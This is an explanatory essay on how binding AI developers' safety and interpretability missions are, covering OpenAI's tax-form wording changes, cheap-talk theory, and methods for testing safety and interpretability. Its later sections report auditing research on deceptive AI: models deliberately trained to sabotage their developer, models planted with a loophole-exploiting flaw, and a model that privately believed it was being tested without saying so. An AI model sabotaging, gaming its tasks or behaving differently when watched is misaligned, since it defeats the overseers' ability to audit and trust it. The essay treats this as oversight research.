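# AI Developers' Missions of Safe, Interpretable and Verifiable AGI: What Binds Them and How They Can Be Tested

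## What AI developers say their mission is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Several of the companies trying to build it say they have a purpose beyond profit, which they publish as a mission statement. The words "safe", "beneficial", "interpretable" and, occasionally, "verifiable" recur in these statements. An interpretable system is one whose internal workings people can understand well enough to explain and predict what it does. Whether such words constrain a company depends on which document they appear in, who could enforce them, and how specific they are, since a promise can be too vague to break.

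AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's Charter, a page of principles released in 2018 and still on its website in June 2026, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about paid work, but it leaves unclear whether a system that beats people at most office jobs but cannot repair a boiler would qualify. The Charter also doesn't specify who decides. This matters for a mission about AGI because the definition determines when the promise starts to apply.

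Other developers use different terms for their goals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refers to "frontier AI systems" and "advanced AI" on its company page and does not use the term AGI there. Safe Superintelligence and Goodfire, two smaller companies, write about superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any person.

### Who uses which words

OpenAI's mission, in its current short form, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This statement does not include the words "safe", "interpretable" or "verifiable". In the next sentence of its Charter, OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

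Anthropic leads with a different set of three properties. In June 2026, the key sentence on its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, was "We build reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems." (A steerable system is one whose behaviour people can direct.) The rest of the page also emphasizes safety. Anthropic calls itself "an AI safety and research company" and promises "safer" systems under one heading. A few lines further down, however, the key sentence is reworded to begin "We aim to build". "We build interpretable systems" is a factual claim about Claude that a researcher could in principle show to be false, while "We aim to" states an ambition, which a company can hold for decades without achieving it.

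Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, promises safety but not interpretability or verifiability. In August 2025, its *Superintelligence is within reach* gave the company "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company also plans to advance capabilities as quickly as it can "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". This comparison between safety and capability looks testable, but the company offers no scale for either.

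Google DeepMind has described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. When Elon Musk announced xAI in 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Neither statement uses the words "safe", "interpretable" or "verifiable", though "responsibly" in DeepMind's partly conveys the idea of safety.

Interpretability features more prominently in the missions of firms that sell it. Goodfire's mission, according to its *About Us* page in September 2025, is to "deeply understand and thoughtfully design superintelligent AI", and to build such models "safely". Guide Labs, a start-up that announced $9.3 million of seed funding, describes its product as "interpretable and auditable" AI and is unusually specific about what "interpretable" means. It says its prototype language model gives the human-understandable factors behind any output, cites the relevant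 parts of the context, and identifies the training data that most affected the output. A customer could check whether a model does those things, but it is much less clear what a customer of Anthropic would check.

None of these developers claims all three words as its mission, but Metanthropic does. It is a very small laboratory whose company page names one person, its founder Ekjot Singh. It describes itself as "dedicated to building verifiable, interpretable, and safe artificial intelligence systems". Much of the rest of the page closely follows Anthropic's. Both companies list "Act for the global good", "Do the simple thing that works" and "Be helpful, honest, and harmless" among their values, and both call themselves a "high-trust, low-ego organization". Metanthropic makes the most complete promise of these companies, with the fewest visible means of keeping it. A mission statement takes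 little effort to write, so its ambition is poor evidence about the company behind it.

### Two meanings of "verifiable"

"Verifiable", the word that the large developers leave out, is also ambiguous. A *verifiable system* is an AI system with some properties that people can prove or check against a written specification. For instance, an engineer might specify that a controller never issues a command above a set limit, then show that no permitted input makes the system break this rule. Metanthropic seems to use the word this way when it describes outputs "bound by verifiable constraints".

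A *verifiable claim* is a statement about a developer's conduct that an outsider can check without taking the developer's word. OpenAI made several statements of roughly this type in its tax return for 2024. It reported that its nonprofit set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, that the committee worked for 90 days on recommendations in five areas, and that OpenAI adopted them. Outsiders can confirm fairly easily that the committee exists, but they would need access to the company to confirm that OpenAI adopted the recommendations in a way that changed what staff do.

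Either kind of verifiability can exist without the other. A developer could prove a theorem about a model but keep the proof, the specification and the model secret, so the public would have to trust that the proof applies to the product on sale. Another could open all its records to inspectors even though nobody was able to prove anything of interest about its models. A proof also covers only the conditions that someone has written down. There is no accepted written specification of "safe", so "verifiably safe" can only mean safe in the respects that somebody specified.

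Guide Labs' term "auditable" falls somewhere in between. One of the company's examples is a loan officer who wants to verify whether a language model is unfairly relying on race or gender. The loan officer works outside the developer and checks the system one decision at a time, without a general proof of how it behaves.

OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Outsiders mostly cannot check whether OpenAI keeps this commitment. They would probably notice if it stopped competing, but they could not easily show that it had failed to stop when it should have, because someone has to judge which projects are value-aligned and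 how likely they are to succeed, and the Charter gives that job to no one outside the company.

### One company, several documents

A company may word its mission differently in different places. The governance section of Anthropic's page gives a second version, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Such a company must state that benefit in its certificate of incorporation, so this version has a legal role that the sentence about reliable, interpretable and steerable systems lacks. But it omits "interpretable", the most testable word in Anthropic's mission, which appears instead in marketing copy that the company can edit whenever it likes.

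OpenAI has used more versions of its mission. A letter from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024), which asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI, quoted the purpose in the company's state nonprofit registration as research to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity". By then OpenAI had dropped "digital intelligence" from the mission in its federal tax forms. The Charter began as a statement of principles but has since gained standing, because the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 require the for-profit company to adopt it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring.

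OpenAI's tax forms are the best record of how the wording of its mission has changed, because it has to file one every year. US charities report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 990, a public document that asks them to describe their mission briefly. An officer signs it under penalties of perjury. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the IRS can use the answer to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. In its recent forms, OpenAI adds that every related organization is "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission. Those organizations include the business that sells ChatGPT.

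### OpenAI's tax forms, 2016 to 2024

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page lists nine of these forms, for 2016 to 2024. Willison, a software developer, compared the nine mission statements and found five changes.

| Form for | Aim | Words about safety | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, 2017 | "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version; includes a wish to share plans and capabilities openly |
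| 2018, 2019 | Same | Same | The sentence about openness goes |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" after "humanity" | Same | "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes" |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | OpenAI now builds the safe AI itself |
| 2022, 2023 | The same, but AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "safely", plus "safe AI technology" as before | Almost nothing |
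| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" goes, after eight forms |

OpenAI tends to sign its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* in November of the year after the one it covers, so the year on the form doesn't show when OpenAI chose the words. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the return for 2023, the last with "safely" in the mission, on 13 November 2024. He signed the return for 2024, the first without it, on 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after the restructuring closed.

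The deletion reached a wide audience in February 2026, partly through a Fortune article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, in which Gioino (2026) wrongly wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. The word appears in the mission in only two forms, starting with OpenAI's return for 2022. The 2018 form, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, the return for 2020 and the 2021 mission reproduced by Intellispect all have "safe AI technology" but not "safely". The list of wordings at the end of Gioino's article shows the same for the remaining years. The headline is also off by one, since six wordings make five changes. The weaker claim that all eight earlier forms mentioned safety somewhere in the mission, and that the ninth does not, is true.

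The idea of safety still appears elsewhere in the ninth form. On the same page as the new mission, in the account of the year's work, OpenAI explains the Safety and Security Committee by the importance of "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity", which is almost word for word the old mission. Someone seems to have replaced the mission line and left the paragraph below it unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate effort to remove safety from the document.

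Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the change while reviewing the form for 2024. He argues in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the new wording signals that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of the safety of its products. He points to the timing, the lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, and a report that the company had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. He acknowledges that OpenAI still writes about safety when it discusses the mission on its website. He also argues, more narrowly, that if neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold either board accountable for it.

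In a partial explanation quoted by Gioino, OpenAI said that it had rephrased the mission and planned to pursue it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". It added, "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." On this account, safety became part of the company's method instead of its goal.

The history partly supports OpenAI's explanation. The short sentence predates 2025 and is how the Charter states the mission. OpenAI's chair used it when he announced the restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), and again for the nonprofit the following March in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026). The tax form therefore adopted wording that OpenAI was already using elsewhere, so the loss of one adverb is weak evidence that OpenAI's intentions changed. But the explanation doesn't account for why OpenAI did not also carry over the Charter's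 next sentence, which is about safe and beneficial AGI.

Ebrahim's narrower argument also survives, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. The short sentence arguably implies safety from catastrophes, since AGI that harmed people on a large scale would not benefit all of humanity. It less clearly excludes a product that helps most users and badly hurts a few, which might well count as a benefit overall but would not be safe. The new mission is also narrower. Read literally, it is about AGI, while the old one covered the "safe AI technology" that OpenAI develops and deploys, including whatever it sells today. The Charter's place in the restructuring agreements partly fills these gaps, though on safety the Charter promises only that OpenAI "will attempt" to build safe AGI.

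The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may matter more than the deletion of "safely", which got the headlines. The financial phrase was in the mission on eight forms, while "safely" was on two. It was also more concrete, because an outsider can assess whether it is true by looking at a company's investors and what it owes them. After the restructuring, outside investors and employees held roughly three-quarters of the for-profit company's stock.

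## What makes a stated mission binding

OpenAI reworded the mission on its tax form five times in nine years, and each change was easy to make. Economists would class most mission statements as cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender gives up nothing to send, that the receiver cannot verify and that commit nobody to anything. Cheap talk can be true, but a careless company can publish the same sentence as a careful one, so the sentence alone does little to help readers tell them apart.

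### Why words can fail to bind

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982. In it, one party knows a fact, and another must act after hearing only what the first chooses to say. To apply this to AI, suppose a developer's level of care is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the public wants to trust the developer exactly as much as its care warrants. The developer wants slightly more trust than that, say by 0.1. Precise claims then fail, because a developer at 0.5 would claim 0.6, and the public, expecting this, would discount any number it heard.

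A less precise message can still be credible. Suppose developers above 0.3 call themselves careful and the rest do not. The public's best guess is then 0.65 for a developer that makes the claim and 0.15 for one that doesn't. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like a trust level of 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so neither it nor any developer above or below it gains by lying. Developers in this example can't credibly convey anything more precise. If developers instead wanted 0.25 or more of extra trust, even this two-way claim would stop being credible and the public would learn nothing from it, which game theorists call babbling.

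Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a case in which the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, so no message is informative. A developer that wants as much trust as it can get is in roughly that position. But talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly align. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that informal talk generally works and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Hiring is a plausible case of partial alignment, since the company and the applicant both lose if the applicant joins and hates the work.

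Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, explained around 1960 that a party must give up some of its own freedom to make a promise or threat believable. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has reason to expect a fight. A company can similarly give an outsider the power to punish it, or stake something it would lose if it broke its word.

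AI developers have difficulty binding themselves to a mission, according to the law scholar Roberto Tallarita, who wrote about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. No contract can specify in advance which chief executive a board should hire or how it should weigh safety against revenue in unforeseen situations, and a company with too many fixed constraints could not compete. The board therefore keeps wide discretion. Tallarita concludes that a developer can make its mission credible only by giving outsiders both the power to enforce it and a strong incentive to do so.

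### Five questions to ask of a promise

Breaking a promise has consequences for a company only if somebody can recognize the breach, finds out about it, is able to respond, and can do so in a way that harms the company. The company must also be unable to avoid those consequences by changing the promise first. Each of these five conditions gives a question to ask about a stated mission.

1. **Is it specific enough to break?** A reader should be able to describe conduct that would violate it. Courts often dismiss vaguer language as puffery, meaning praise or aspiration that no reasonable person would rely on.
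2. **Can an outsider see a breach?** If only the company holds the evidence, the public depends on leaks, lawsuits or the company's own honesty.
3. **Who may act on one?** This could be a regulator, a customer with a contract, a shareholder with a vote or an employee who can resign.
4. **What does the breach cost?** The penalty has to outweigh what the company would gain by breaking its word when the temptation is greatest.
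5. **Who can rewrite the promise?** A company that can amend its promise in time never has to break it. Several developers have already amended the safety frameworks they wrote for themselves.

One bad answer can undo four good ones. A precise promise with a large penalty is worth little if nobody can detect a breach.

Safe Superintelligence's promise of "a safe superintelligence" does poorly on nearly all five questions. Without a published test for "safe", it is hard to say which release would break the promise. Outsiders might learn that the system was unsafe only when it did serious harm, and penalizing the company then would be of limited use. Investors could act sooner, through whatever rights their contracts give them, but they may care more about getting the product early than about making it safer. The company can also change the promise by editing its own web page. Its promise to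 have only "one product" is much firmer, because anyone could see if the company started selling a chatbot, and its staff and investors would have an obvious complaint.

Anthropic says it builds "interpretable" systems but does not specify how much of a system must be explained to qualify. Researchers can explain only some of what a language model does, so the claim may be true or false of the same model depending on where the threshold is set. Checking the claim also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders rely heavily on the company's own research.

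A contract could fix much of this. Suppose a bank bought a model on the written condition that it identify the factors behind every loan decision, which is close to what Guide Labs advertises. The bank could test the outputs, withhold payment if they fell short and refuse a change in terms. This would make interpretability an enforceable requirement, though it would still be technically hard to establish that the stated factors really drove each decision.

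### The Charter's promise to assist a rival

The clause in OpenAI's Charter about helping a competitor looks like a much more serious commitment than either of these. It describes an action, gives a probability and a time limit, and conflicts with the company's commercial interest. OpenAI's stated reason for it was a worry that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and the trigger is worded loosely enough that it could easily say no.

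The rival must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the Charter defines neither term. It must also come close to building AGI "before we do", which requires OpenAI to compare the rival's progress with its own. This condition is hardest to establish in a tight race, the situation the clause was written for, because no company is clearly ahead. A company's leaders also tend to be optimistic about their own chances.

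OpenAI calls a better-than-even chance of success within two years only a "typical" condition that "might" apply, and whether a rival meets it is a matter of opinion. If outside forecasters put a rival's chance at 60% and OpenAI's leaders put it at 45%, OpenAI has not broken its promise, and nobody can easily show that the leaders privately believed 60%.

If OpenAI decided that a rival had met the conditions, the two companies would still have to negotiate an agreement, and if they failed to reach one, OpenAI could blame the terms. The Charter doesn't specify whether assistance means money, computing power, staff or all of these, or whether OpenAI would have to stop selling ChatGPT.

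The Charter gives no outsider a right to invoke the clause. Since the 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have had some leverage, because they obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, the most important one requires the new corporation's directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. Standing aside for a competitor might count as such a decision, but it might equally count as business strategy.

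OpenAI has more to lose by keeping the promise, which could mean giving up most of its business, than by breaking it, which would bring criticism. By April 2026 Anthropic, a rival that calls itself a safety company, was valued at about $800 billion, on par with OpenAI (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). The two companies were competing hard, and outsiders cannot use the clause to show that they should not have been.

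That month OpenAI published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which omits the assist clause and does not mention the Charter. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's expectation that it will at times need to "collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That expectation does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles.

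Desmarais concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. The evidence doesn't quite support that, since OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter. But leaving the clause out of the new document at least played it down. Altman also promised in that document to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change. That promise is specific enough to test, and the document does poorly on it because Altman doesn't explain why the clause is missing.

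Altman has a reasonable argument for keeping principles flexible. He recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and that the worry turned out to be misplaced. A permanent promise based on that 2019 worry would not have improved safety. This supports having a procedure for changing promises, ideally one that involves someone outside the company. It is a weaker argument for letting the company change them alone.

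### What research on corporate statements has found

AI developers are too few and too new for a statistical study of their missions, but researchers have studied the statements of ordinary companies. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) examined the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, listed on their websites in 2011. 85% of the companies advertised some values. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70% each. Advertising these values was related to customer satisfaction, but not to profitability, stock market valuation or the number of class action lawsuits. Most of these outcomes measure business success, so the study doesn't directly test whether companies keep their word, though the result for lawsuits comes closer. The paper suggests that many advertised values may be empty talk, since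 a company can claim them without giving anything up.

A more direct test comes from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. In August 2019, 181 of them signed a statement that companies should deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) read more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies whose chief executives had signed. In the two years after the signing, 105 of these companies updated their corporate governance guidelines, which describe whose interests the board should serve. Only nine changed their language about corporate purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first.

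Shareholders also submitted 42 proposals asking 26 of the companies to act on the statement, and the companies opposed every one. Apple told the US securities regulator that its chief executive's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy". JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive had chaired the Roundtable, saw "virtually no difference" between the statement and what it already did. These replies are weaker evidence than the guidelines, because a company trying to keep a proposal off the ballot has good reason to argue that it already complies. But they suggest that the companies did not regard the signature as a new obligation. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was mostly for show.

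A company's documents don't necessarily show how it behaves, and a company that already treated its workers well could honestly sign the statement and change nothing. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) argue similarly in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* that signing signals what kind of company the signatory is. They argue that signing is riskier for an insincere company, because it is more likely to act against the statement later and be publicly shamed. They found that signatories had higher ratings than other US public companies in 2019 for their treatment of employees, communities, human rights and the environment. Signatories were also 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

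Neither result is very strong. Scholars disagree about whether such ratings measure anything meaningful, as the authors acknowledge. Signing predicted later improvement only for employees and communities, and the finding for employees is not especially robust. The Russian comparison controls for company size, debt and, in most versions, industry, but apparently not for whether a company had any business in Russia to close. This could matter a lot because signatories tend to be large multinationals.

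Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same statement. They found no evidence that signatories treated these groups better before or after signing, and found that signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers. Legal violations are arguably the better measure, since a company has less influence over its enforcement record than over what it reports to a ratings agency. Even if Dammann and Lawrence are right, they have shown that a statement can reveal what a company is already like, which is useful to an investor but does not stop the company from changing its mind.

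### Whether vague missions still matter

A mission too vague to enforce in court could still influence a company from the inside. Guiso and colleagues argue that advertising a value attracts employees who share it and can then enforce it on one another. A court would need proof that an employee had treated customers badly, but coworkers can lose respect for that employee as soon as they notice. Simple, broad rules suit this kind of enforcement better than detailed ones because violations are easier to spot, so a mission's vagueness might help employees enforce it.

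The evidence supports part of this. The same researchers used surveys that asked employees at 679 companies whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had stock market valuations, relative to the value of their assets, that were 0.19 standard deviations higher. The values that companies advertised on their websites were mostly unrelated to performance. The link between employees' views and valuation is only a correlation, and the companies had all applied for a list of the best places to work.

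Clarity also seems to matter. Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019), in *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, analysed about 500,000 survey responses and found that employees' sense of purpose was not related to financial performance by itself, but was where employees also reported clear direction from management. The beliefs of middle managers and professional staff drove the result. The researchers wrote in ProMarket (2021) that the sense of purpose weakens further down the hierarchy. An AI developer whose engineers all want AGI to benefit humanity may get little from that agreement until someone explains what it means for their work on the next release.

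Google's "Don't be evil" shows what employees can do with a vague phrase. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, included it in a letter to future shareholders in the prospectus for the company's 2004 stock market listing. They argued that shareholders would do better in the long run if Google did good things for the world, even if it gave up some short-term gains. A company can be liable for false statements in a prospectus, but this phrase didn't specify any conduct that a shareholder could call a breach. The founders' shares also carried ten votes each, so other investors had little chance of outvoting them.

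The motto was more useful to employees. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter that cited it and demanded that Google leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. The motto had helped staff win a much more specific promise, but Google had written that promise itself and could change it. In February 2025 it removed the exclusion for weapons.

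Staff can also push against the mission, because employees who own shares in an AI developer lose money if the mission gets in the way of growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls such people "superstakeholders" and argues that they pull OpenAI and Anthropic towards profit even though both companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders. Its main example is the role of OpenAI's staff in reversing the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Recruiting people who believe in the mission gives only limited protection if the company pays them in stock.

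Shivaram Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that, until someone can enforce corporate pledges, customer pressure is the best remaining option, though customers can act only on the information they can get. Desmarais reported that some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in early 2026 after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War. That contract was public and easy to understand. Customers would find it much harder to react to a safety test that OpenAI skipped, or to a meeting where its leaders decided that no rival was close enough to assist.

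## Testing whether a system is safe, interpretable or verifiable

To find out whether a company kept a promise about its product, somebody has to measure the product. Developers can measure parts of safety by observing a model's behavior, although a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Researchers have proposed several tests of interpretability but have not agreed on what counts as passing. Verification has the clearest standard, because a proof is either valid or not, but most verification proofs so far concern ordinary software rather than AI models.

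### Safe: what a clean test record shows

Testers usually assess a model's safety by giving it tasks and seeing what it does. They write prompts or build simulated workplaces, run the model many times, and have people or another model grade the results. In red-teaming, they try to make the model misbehave. One bad output shows that a model can fail in some respect, but showing that it doesn't fail, or fails very rarely, is much harder.

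Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly set the upper bound on p at the value where this chance drops to 5%, since a higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

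After 10,000 clean trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. To show a rate below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million clean trials. A single failure among them would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the developer would need more trials to show the same rate.

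*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. This is right, but "probably" is weak. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing the million miles without one, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

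Real tests usually justify a weaker claim than the formula suggests, because they break its assumptions. If testers write 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times with small changes in wording, perhaps only a little over 100 of the 10,000 trials are independent, and the bound could be close to 3%. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles. The trials also have to resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people who get used to autonomous cars may start to drive more aggressively around them, which would make the clean million miles a poor guide. Models that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, which weakens the inference further.

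The formula is least helpful for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. A model that fails on one in a million ordinary questions might fail nearly every time for someone who has found the right trick. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. For misuse, the skilled effort needed to find a first successful attack is probably a better measure than a failure rate, though that effort can fall quickly once attackers share what they know.

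Developers can get a stronger result by combining safeguards. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to at most 1 in 10,000 requests, and a separate filter misses at most 1 in 100 harmful answers. If the two fail independently, at most 1 in a million requests gets a harmful answer that the filter misses. But independence is hard to achieve, because a request written in an obscure code might confuse the model and the filter for the same reason. In the worst case, the filter misses every harmful answer the model gives, and the limit stays at 1 in 10,000.

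Some harms are so severe that even one occurrence would be too many, and no realistic number of trials can rule them out. For these, developers often test whether a model is capable of causing the harm. A model that doesn't know how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't help someone do it, however cleverly they ask. This argument for safety holds only while the model lacks the ability, so it gets weaker as models improve.

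A clean result means more if the testers have shown that their test can detect problems. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that it had trained models to sabotage the company and then checked whether its usual pre-release audit would catch them. According to the report's title, the audit can catch an "overt" saboteur. A model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch and more worrying.

To make "safe" testable, a developer would have to name a kind of failure, a setting and a maximum rate. For example, it might claim that a bank's chatbot gives customers a wrong account balance in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, which about 300,000 test conversations without such an error could confirm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set such limits as a curve, with a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. Separately, outside reviewers such as METR have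 started to examine whether developers really ran the tests they describe.

Engineers in other fields often understand what they build well enough to rule out many failures without having to observe them. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Interpretability research aims to give AI developers a similar understanding of their systems.

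### Interpretable: what it means to explain a model

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so if it does something odd, they can usually trace the cause. Developers instead train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, and nobody chooses what each number does. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". His statement fits the phrase "working to build" interpretable systems, on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, better than "We build", on its company page.

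The most ambitious approach to the problem is mechanistic interpretability, a kind of reverse engineering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as finding the causal relationships and exact computations that turn inputs into outputs. For example, a researcher who learns that a model tends to refuse requests about weapons would also want to know which internal parts recognize the request, how those parts trigger the refusal, and what would stop them from doing so.

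Researchers first looked at single neurons, the small units that make up a network. Some clearly detected one thing, such as wheels in photographs, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Around 2023, researchers began using a technique called a sparse autoencoder to separate these mixed responses into "features", combinations of neurons that each correspond to a more distinct concept.

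Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. Researchers also trace "circuits", the chains by which features affect one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but as of April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number, by hand.

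### Possible pass marks for interpretability

These findings don't settle when a developer may call its model interpretable. Amodei argued that governments should not yet make companies inspect their models this way, partly because it was unclear what a law should require. The published research suggests some possible criteria.

One way to test an explanation of a model is to predict what happens when someone changes the model's internals. If the account of the Dallas question is right, a researcher who suppresses the Texas feature and activates one for California should get the answer Sacramento. Anthropic intervened more crudely by amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model keep bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such experiments are good evidence that a feature has a causal role. But researchers tend to publish the circuits they managed to explain,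 so a fair test would have someone else pick the behaviour at random.

Another test is to find a flaw that somebody has planted in a model. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic secretly gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise doesn't show how much the tools contributed, since the teams could also question the model and study its behaviour.

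*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. It uses two copies of the model. The first takes a list of activations, the numbers that pass through the network at a given moment, and writes a description. The second rebuilds the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal activity.

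The researchers gave this tool to AI agents investigating a model with a deliberately planted misalignment. These agents did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the training data that produced the flaw. This matters because an auditor who can search that data may find the flaw without understanding the model. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

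The tool's explanations can still mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or even readable explanations, and they confirmed their case studies with other methods. They also released versions for popular open models, so outsiders can test the technique on those models, but they can't repeat the audit of Claude without its weights.

Tests with planted flaws also provide limited evidence when they cover only a few models. If auditors examine ten flawed models and find the flaw in every one, the 95% upper bound on the share they would miss is still 26%. The auditors should also examine some sound models without knowing which are which, since people who expect a flaw will often think they have found one. A flaw that researchers insert may also be simpler than one that develops by accident over months of training.

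### Anthropic's 2027 target and its new priorities

Amodei came closest to setting an official pass mark. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems. The two dates are in some tension, because a method that reliably detects most problems is already much of the way to such an MRI, but the 2027 date is a company goal and the later one is a personal forecast.

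Testing whether interpretability finds most of a model's problems would require a random sample of those problems. Nobody can draw one, because nobody has a list of the problems that remain undetected. With such a sample, finding five out of five would be fairly strong evidence, because if interpretability missed half or more of all problems, it would have at most about a 3% chance of finding all five.

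Twenty months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had historically worked towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

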